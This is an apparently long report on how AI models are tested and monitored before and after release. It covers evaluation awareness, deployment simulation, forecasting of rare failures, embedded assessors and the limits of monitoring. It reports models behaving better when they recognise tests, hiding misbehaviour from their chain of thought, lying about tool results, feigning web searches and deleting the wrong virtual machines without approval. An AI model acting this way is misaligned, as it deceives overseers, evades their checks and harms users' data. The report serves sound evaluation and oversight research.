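If the model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the developer's estimate from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If it recognises the test half the time, the estimate falls only to about 6 percent. If it always recognises the test, the estimate stays at 10 percent. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) therefore argue that evaluations have to allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

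To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the task the same. Hobbhahn (2025), chief executive of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour.

In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). These results come from a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls them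 very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also sometimes cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, although its cheating rate was close to zero on most of the tasks designed as traps. Its good record on those tasks may therefore come partly from recognising traps.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess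 about the purpose.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The line that peralice added indicated both that the model was being tested and that the test measured its behaviour. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning it would otherwise respect, while one that recognises the safety test may behave unusually well. Developers therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

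Models also seem increasingly aware that they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes passages from the GPT-6.2 Astra system card that report more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

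Testers often detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging also comes from chains of thought. This evidence may become less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it.

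METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR took some reassurance from this openness, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. The reassurance is limited, because a model with worse tendencies could have more reason to hide them. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since they may have learned to evade detection. This concern is sound, because fewer detected problems could mean better behaviour or better concealment, and tests of the finished model alone may not distinguish the two.

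### Why testing the final model can be too late

By the time a model is tested just before public release, the developer's staff have already begun to use it. Some risks arise during that use or even during training. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR said that developers should ideally assess such risks before or during training.

OpenAI trained a model to work on tasks for long periods. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. If OpenAI had rerun the old tests before a public release, it would have missed the same failures.

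Apollo Research makes a similar argument, citing several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control, including one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gear Live (2026) reported that OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on models headed for deployment. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that AI monitors now provide the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. An outsider who tests only the released model does not learn whether those monitors work.

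Testing can itself have real consequences. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while trying to get into the simulated network in a UK cyber evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute said a possible contributing cause was that it had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. That moves the decision to a better point, but it still concerns a finished model. Apollo wants developers to be able to support four claims, set out in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026):

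- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
- strong tests found no tendency to do so;
- the model never attempted it during internal use;
- the developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

Conventional pre-release tests address only claims like the second. Checking the others requires training records, logs of internal use and access to the monitoring system.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a broader version of this objection, drawn from safety engineering. It argues that AI *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, rely too heavily on the developer's failure to find problems at release. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced hazards throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. The comparison has limits, since nobody designs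 a neural network's behaviour part by part as engineers design an engine. But developers can still record why they chose particular training data and rewards and how they responded to problems, which they cannot learn from testing the final model.

### Embedded assessors

One response is to let independent assessors work inside the company. METR ran an early version of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

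Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, were to start six weeks of on-site work in early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and cheating. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and to raw chains of thought. The assessors can also read safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Unlike someone who can only send prompts to a finished model, they can therefore check whether a test measures what OpenAI thinks it measures, and look for problems that arose before the final version.

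OpenAI keeps considerable control. It approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and has editorial control of its report, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. The full findings, which may cover those models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says that embedded assessment cannot replace other forms of public oversight.

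Confidentiality limited METR's ordinary evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as well. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk based on non-public information. METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### How much time outside testers get

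Some outside testers have had no time with a model before release, some have had less than a week, and others have had more than 20 working days. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, shortly before its launch that month, and published the results on December 1. A few days can be enough to run an existing test, but testers who find something odd need longer to design new tasks, repair faulty ones and check whether a failure comes from the model or the test.

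In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But that month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the testing is.

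Early access also does not guarantee a good test. IAPS argues that the evaluators METR, Apollo and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and model access they need for rigorous testing. Thirty days would be enough to run Zero Energy many times, but not to build a range like it, which took AISI five months. Access can also begin after the developer's staff have started using the model.

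## Forecasting failures in use before release

To estimate before release how often a model will fail in ordinary use, a developer needs conversations like those the model will have. The closest substitute is past conversations with its predecessor. OpenAI replays these with the new model in place of the old one, a method it calls *deployment simulation*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) turned the results into numerical forecasts and checked them against live traffic.

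### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
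4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix the instructions of an AI grader and count how often it flags a response. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers used conversations with earlier models to forecast misbehaviour by each of the last three. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate speech, and nine kinds of misalignment, such as lying about a tool's results.

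The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts therefore came after the release, but knowledge of the outcomes could not have influenced them.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumed that every rate would match the previous model's.

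### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The comparison with difficult prompts covered nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

That is a good result, but a developer does not know before release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 cases the gap was smaller, with the simulation correct on 20 and the difficult prompts on 16. The difficult prompts missed six of the 13 large changes. Three of those six were in extremist content, where the prompts gave a failure rate of 0.0 percent for every model and so indicated no direction. Only four of the large changes came with GPT-5.4, the only release forecast blind. The simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts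 got two.

The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 responses would typically come out as about 15 or 7. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much better than that and some much worse:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
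|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that rates stay the same. The registered test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and there the simulation mostly added error. It was closer in only three of the nine categories that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the 11 that changed by more. It is therefore more useful for warning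 of large changes than for replacing the last measured rate.

The evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better than difficult prompts do is also weaker than the final analysis suggests. That analysis favoured the simulation in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). However, the team had corrected an error in the rates it derived from the difficult prompts after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the result as confirmatory. The same test on the forecasts registered before release gave *p* = 0.13.

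The method's best evidence and its worst error both involve *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, although its rate had more than tripled.

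An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. From a sample of about 700,000 responses, the team concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases, and almost certainly at least ten. The conclusion assumes that the audit would detect anything that occurs ten times, and the only evidence for this is that it could detect calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

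### Where the errors came from

To separate the causes of error, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages are the same in both, so any difference between this replay and real use must come from the simulated setting or chance. They then compared this replay with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations to show the effect of using older messages.

The simulated setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated responses through a different system from the live product, and they have since addressed this. The result is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But it comes from a single transition between two similar models, so it does not show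 that changes in use will continue to matter this little.

Repairing a simulation can also make earlier forecasts harder to check. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation significantly. It therefore could not complete the fifth step for that release. OpenAI could avoid this problem by running the old and new versions of the simulation side by side for one release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation showed no calculator hacking. Given the earlier error, that result is reassuring only if the repairs fixed whatever had hidden the behaviour.

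Real rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly figures and found that rates typically varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came between models. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users' behaviour does not explain all of the variation. The researchers checked the GPT-5.4 forecasts against two weeks of traffic in March 2026. A forecast that was right for those weeks could have been wrong a month later, even with the same model. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations to keep the forecast closer to current use.

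### Do models recognise a replayed conversation?

Replay might also make models less likely to recognise tests, since most of each conversation is real. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 by asking separate copies of the model whether a finished conversation came from a test. They also used monitors to search the model's chain of thought for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

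| Source of the responses | Classified as a test when asked | States that it is an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
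| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copies recognised 98.9 to 100 percent of the ordinary tests as tests. They mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The live conversations they mistook for tests largely involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Replayed and live conversations are identical up to the last response, so they should look alike unless the simulation adds signs that give it away. In chat, the simulation apparently added none. The first column also measures what the model can tell when asked, not what it thinks about while working. GPT-5.2 never said it was in an alignment test while working on SWE-Bench, though it could always identify the finished work as a test.

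The advantage is smaller for newer models and for work with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in replayed programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76 percent. Awareness was still much more common in Apollo Research's purpose-built tests, where GPT-6 Astra expressed it in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it could reason.

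### Replaying work that uses tools

A coding agent may use files, programs and network services hundreds of times, and the results depend on the state of those systems when it does so. Researchers can rarely rebuild that state exactly. They also cannot safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to network services. A judge model saw a real and a simulated version of the same work and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the simulated version fooled the judge 11.6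 percent of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce. The team had tuned the simulator's instructions over eight rounds. Results were somewhat worse for later models, and OpenAI reported 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of staff use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI defines severe unwanted actions as those that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it deleted three others without asking. However, some of the replayed tasks came from staff using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was partly a forecast about a model already in use.

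OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found 34 severe actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 69 percent, if the flagged actions are independent. The reduction was about the same in tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. However, the monitor looked for misbehaviour in the chain of thought, where GPT-6 Astra is less likely to reveal it, so part of the improvement could be a change in what the model writes down.

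### What outsiders can do with public data

Only OpenAI has recent ChatGPT conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat its forecasts. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. They replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, the WildChat forecasts were right in 64 percent of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50 percent.

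That is better than one might expect, given how old the conversations are. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that WildChat also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate. But errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with work by agents. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, which makes them very different from long programming tasks.

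Outside researchers usually cannot see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to judge from the answer alone. An outside auditor could use WildChat to compare chatbots roughly, but not to certify how often a coding agent will do something destructive.

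### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI's own data also has gaps. The chat study left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. High-stakes uses may well be more common in some of these than in ordinary chat.

Rare failures are a more basic problem. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A larger replay would lower that limit only in proportion to its size. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests, which can be used to look for rare failures directly.

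The method also cannot show how people will react to the new model. It generates only one response, so it misses what happens when a user pushes back, follows bad advice or gradually leads the model into bad behavior. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That result may hold for average rates in chat but not for harms that build up over a long conversation.

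New abilities create a similar gap. If the new model is the first that can control a user's computer, none of the old conversations contain requests to do so. Users also give harder tasks to a model they trust more. The replay is therefore less accurate when the new model differs from the old one, which is when a developer has the most to learn.

### Extrapolating from small tests to heavy use

A different approach tries to predict failures too rare to appear in the test at all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a single response gives only a yes or no. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might refuse it every time, or might comply once in 10,000 attempts. They call the probability that a particular query produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*, *p*. If users send *n* queries and get one response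 to each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest *p*. A small test probably contains no query as effective as the best one among millions, so the method estimates how the highest *p* grows with the number of queries. It first converts each probability into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

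Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows three general shapes for the top end of such scores. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. For high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ then lies close to a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Let ψₙ be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives

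ψₙ ≈ −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Converting back to the corresponding probability *p*ₙ gives

−ln *p*ₙ ≈ e^(*b*/*a*) · *n*^(1/*a*)

So −ln *p*ₙ shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁶, and the highest *p* is 10⁻⁴. Going from the top query in 100 to the top query in 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives a highest *p* of 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2 percent, among 10,000 queries, and a further third gives about 1.7 percent among 100,000. With one response per query, the original test would almost certainly have found no failures.

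To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50 for the Gumbel method and about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method. Underestimates matter more for a safety decision than the average error does, because they may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

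Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model, but a real answer could give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key term. The average error was only about a factor of 1.5, but the experiment needed at least a million responses for each substance.

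The method assumes that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries. That assumption fails if an attacker learns from each refusal or if ordinary users start asking different things. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because generating billions of queries would have been too expensive. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries in use spans six orders of magnitude. They expect the line to continue that far, but the forecast would rest on ten data points and an untested assumption about the tail.

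A developer could combine the two methods by fitting the Gumbel line to replayed conversations, though this would require generating many responses to each. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could also find rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated rates for this oversampling. They note that this would still miss failures that arise only from a model's new abilities, if the old conversations give it too few chances to use them.

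## What monitoring can and cannot detect

Replaying old conversations cannot show how people will react to a new model, and it misses most rare failures. A developer can learn about both by monitoring the system in use, but will detect a failure only if it leaves evidence and someone understands what that evidence means.

### Where the evidence comes from

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can log the conversations and have another model search them for problems. The model can check far more conversations than people could read, but rare failures are hard to find among the false alarms. Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000, or 1,000 a day. Suppose also that the automated reviewer catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other conversations. It would flag 900 conversations with dangerous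 answers and about 100,000 harmless ones. Staff who checked 1,000 flagged conversations at random would find about nine dangerous answers.

Logs also don't record what happens after a conversation ends. Users know, but few of them tell the developer. People who work on monitoring told Rao and colleagues, for a NIST report, that most users ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Other users don't know that they can report a problem, or never realise that the advice was wrong.

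Incident reports describe a harmful event in some detail, often with some account of its cause. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but each has its own criteria for inclusion, and they depend heavily on news coverage. The reports are useful for learning what kinds of failure happen, but they are poor evidence of how common each kind is.

Auditors deliberately look for failures, but what they can find depends on their access, as Vadlamani and colleagues explain. A developer's own staff can examine the model and its training data, while outside researchers usually see only its inputs and outputs. Even auditors with the same data can disagree about what counts as a failure. ProPublica, a news organisation, examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants because its rates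 of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, because a given score meant the same risk in each group.

Outcome studies track what happens to people after they use a system, ideally comparing them with similar people who did not. They are slow and expensive, but they can reveal harm that nobody recognised when it occurred.

No single organisation has all of this evidence. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes it as divided among the companies that host models, the companies that build applications on them, the users, and the people the applications affect. A host may know which businesses use its model but not what they do with the answers. A job applicant rejected by an AI system may not know that one was used.

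### The NIST study of monitoring

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted statements from both into six categories of monitoring, and listed what participants and papers described as missing or difficult:

| Category | Question | Main difficulties |
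|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable correct answers to compare outputs with; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Separate parts of the system keep separate logs |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little is known about who uses it, what they want and how it changes their behaviour |
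| Security | Can it resist attacks and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Complex, changing laws; little tracking of users who break the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures; harm spread thinly over many people; downloaded models |

Some problems affected every category. Participants lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how, and did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies had little incentive to share unfavourable information. Monitoring long tasks by AI agents was expensive, and qualified staff were hard to find. One participant asked what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly.

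Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, and security came up less. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. This seems plausible, since a developer can study an attack in a laboratory but needs real users to study how people come to rely on a system. The NIST work surveys expert opinion, so it shows where practitioners struggle but does not estimate how many failures they miss. It also covers only papers released by June 2025, before much of the recent growth in agent use.

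### From failure to response

Suppose a man with worsening asthma describes his symptoms to a chatbot, which tells him to see a doctor the next day. The developer can correct the problem only if a record of the conversation exists, either in a log or in a copy the man kept. Someone also has to recognise that the advice was dangerous and report it. The man may not recognise the danger if he assumes that his condition simply got worse overnight, and the emergency doctor may never hear about the chatbot. If someone does report it, an investigator has to connect the report to the right product and version and rule out other explanations, and the developer then has to act on the findings.

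The percentages below are invented to show how losses accumulate. Each is the chance of completing a step once all the earlier ones are complete.

| Step | Chance of completing it | Left from 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| The failure leaves a usable trace | 80% | 800 |
| Someone recognises it | 20% | 160 |
| That person reports it | 30% | 48 |
| An investigator links it to the system | 50% | 24 |
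| The developer responds | 70% | 17 |

No single step looks hopeless, yet fewer than 2 percent of the failures lead to a response. If better logging ensured that every failure left a trace, the number that lead to a response would rise only from 17 to 21, whereas doubling the chance of recognition would raise it to 34. Developers may still prefer to improve their logs, because they control their logs but not whether a doctor asks about a chatbot.

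These losses also make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. Investigators here link only 2.4 percent of failures to the system, so if they linked none in a million conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 125 per million, instead of the 3 per million it would be if they linked every failure.

The failures that get reported are also a biased sample. People are more likely to recognise a sudden death after bizarre advice than a slightly late diagnosis after advice that sounded reasonable. A developer who fixes problems in proportion to the number of reports may therefore spend most of its effort on conspicuous failures. A model that hides its misbehaviour can also prevent people from recognising that there is anything to report.

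A single report can be enough to justify action if it describes something that should never happen. For example, a developer can act on a reproducible case of an agent deleting a customer's data without knowing the failure rate. Reports are much weaker evidence of whether a system fails too often, or more often than another system.

### Why a count of reports is not a failure rate

People can easily misread such counts, for example those for self-driving cars. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines two US reporting schemes. California collected reports of *disengagements*, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode, often because a human driver takes over. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes. Both schemes help regulators notice problems, but neither was designed to rank companies by safety.

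Comparing two companies' crash counts fairly requires knowing how far their cars drove, what share of crashes each company recorded, and where the cars drove. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 20 over 5 million. The second company reports fewer crashes, but its rate is twice as high, at 4 per million miles compared with 2. If the first company's cars record every crash automatically and the second company learns of only half of its crashes, the second company's true rate is 8 per million. Even that comparison may be unfair if the second company drives in a crowded city and the first on quiet suburban roads.

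Federal crash reports on automated vehicles do not include the miles driven. Companies differ in how much they learn about crashes, early reports can be incomplete, and several reports may describe the same crash. California's disengagement reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. A company could also improve its disengagement rate by choosing easier routes.

Lin and colleagues find stronger evidence in a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Researchers could calculate a crash rate because they knew the mileage, but the comparison still depended on matching the roads and driving conditions. Only Waymo had the full mileage data, and it had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues do not think this makes such studies invalid, but they ask operators to disclose their definitions and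 assumptions and let others repeat the analysis where possible. They propose that anyone comparing deployed systems first state the outcome measured, the exposure, the conditions, the data collection method and the basis for comparison.

For a chatbot, even the right unit of exposure is debatable. Suppose a company confirms 40 cases of dangerous triage advice in 10 million health conversations, 1 percent of which concern emergencies. That is 4 cases per million health conversations, but 400 per million emergency conversations. The first rate helps predict how many people the product will harm at its present level of use, while the second is more relevant to someone having an emergency. If more people start using the product for minor complaints, the first rate will fall even if the product handles emergencies no better.

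### When nobody learns the right answer

Counting a system's errors requires knowing the right answers, which researchers call *ground truth*. Chatbot developers often lack it, and some errors are harder to detect than others. An examination can show that a chatbot was too cautious in sending a patient to an emergency department, but the developer may never learn what happened to a patient told to stay at home. A developer relying on the cases it hears about could therefore see many false alarms and few missed emergencies, and make the model less cautious when it should make it more cautious.

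Having another AI model grade the answers avoids the wait, but the grader may share the first model's mistakes and so miss them. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who then checks the grader. Human experts can check a random sample of the grades, but a doctor who reads only the conversation can't examine the patient, which would settle many cases.

Some harm takes years to appear or is spread too thinly for anyone to notice. If a chatbot's advice raised the yearly risk of a heart attack among a million users from 1 percent to 1.05 percent, it would cause 500 heart attacks on top of the 10,000 that would have happened anyway. No doctor could tell which 500 they were, so no incident report would describe them. A study comparing users with similar non-users might detect the difference, but a difference that small could also arise because the users were slightly older. A gradual decline in the system's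 performance can be just as hard to see, even with statistical methods for detecting drift.

### What developers cannot or should not see

Monitoring can be most intrusive where it would be most useful, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and use them for therapy. A complete record of failures would therefore include details of their private lives. Rao and colleagues note that developers may not be able to share logs legally without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Removing names does not always make logs anonymous, because the times and details of an agent's activities could help someone identify its user.

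Summaries of conversations protect people better but lose detail. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, finds patterns across many conversations, but it cannot establish what a user intended by a request. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom. As a more acceptable model, they point to the UK's statistics office, which receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies. A regulator could similarly receive counts of conversations and confirmed failures without reading any messages.

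A developer can monitor a model only while it controls the computers that run the model, or has the cooperation of whoever does. If the developer publishes the *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, anyone can download them and run the model privately, without any logs going back to the developer. Users can also retrain the model, for example to produce material that the original would refuse to produce. The developer can publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but it cannot make them switch or delete their copies. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "impossible to retract".

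After a developer publishes a model's weights, cloud companies may still know which models their customers run, and researchers can test the weights more thoroughly than a model they can reach only through a website. But a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can end most access at once by withdrawing it, whereas it can't stop people from using weights they have already downloaded. The case for publishing weights therefore has to rest more on evidence from before release, and a plan to monitor and correct problems later should count for little.

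### What medicine learned from waiting and from looking

Medical regulators have dealt with these problems for decades. In *passive surveillance*, they wait for doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected harm. In *active surveillance*, they look for it themselves, for instance by searching the health records of everyone who received a drug. A passive system is cheap, covers a whole country and can pick up harm that nobody anticipated, but it misses most events.

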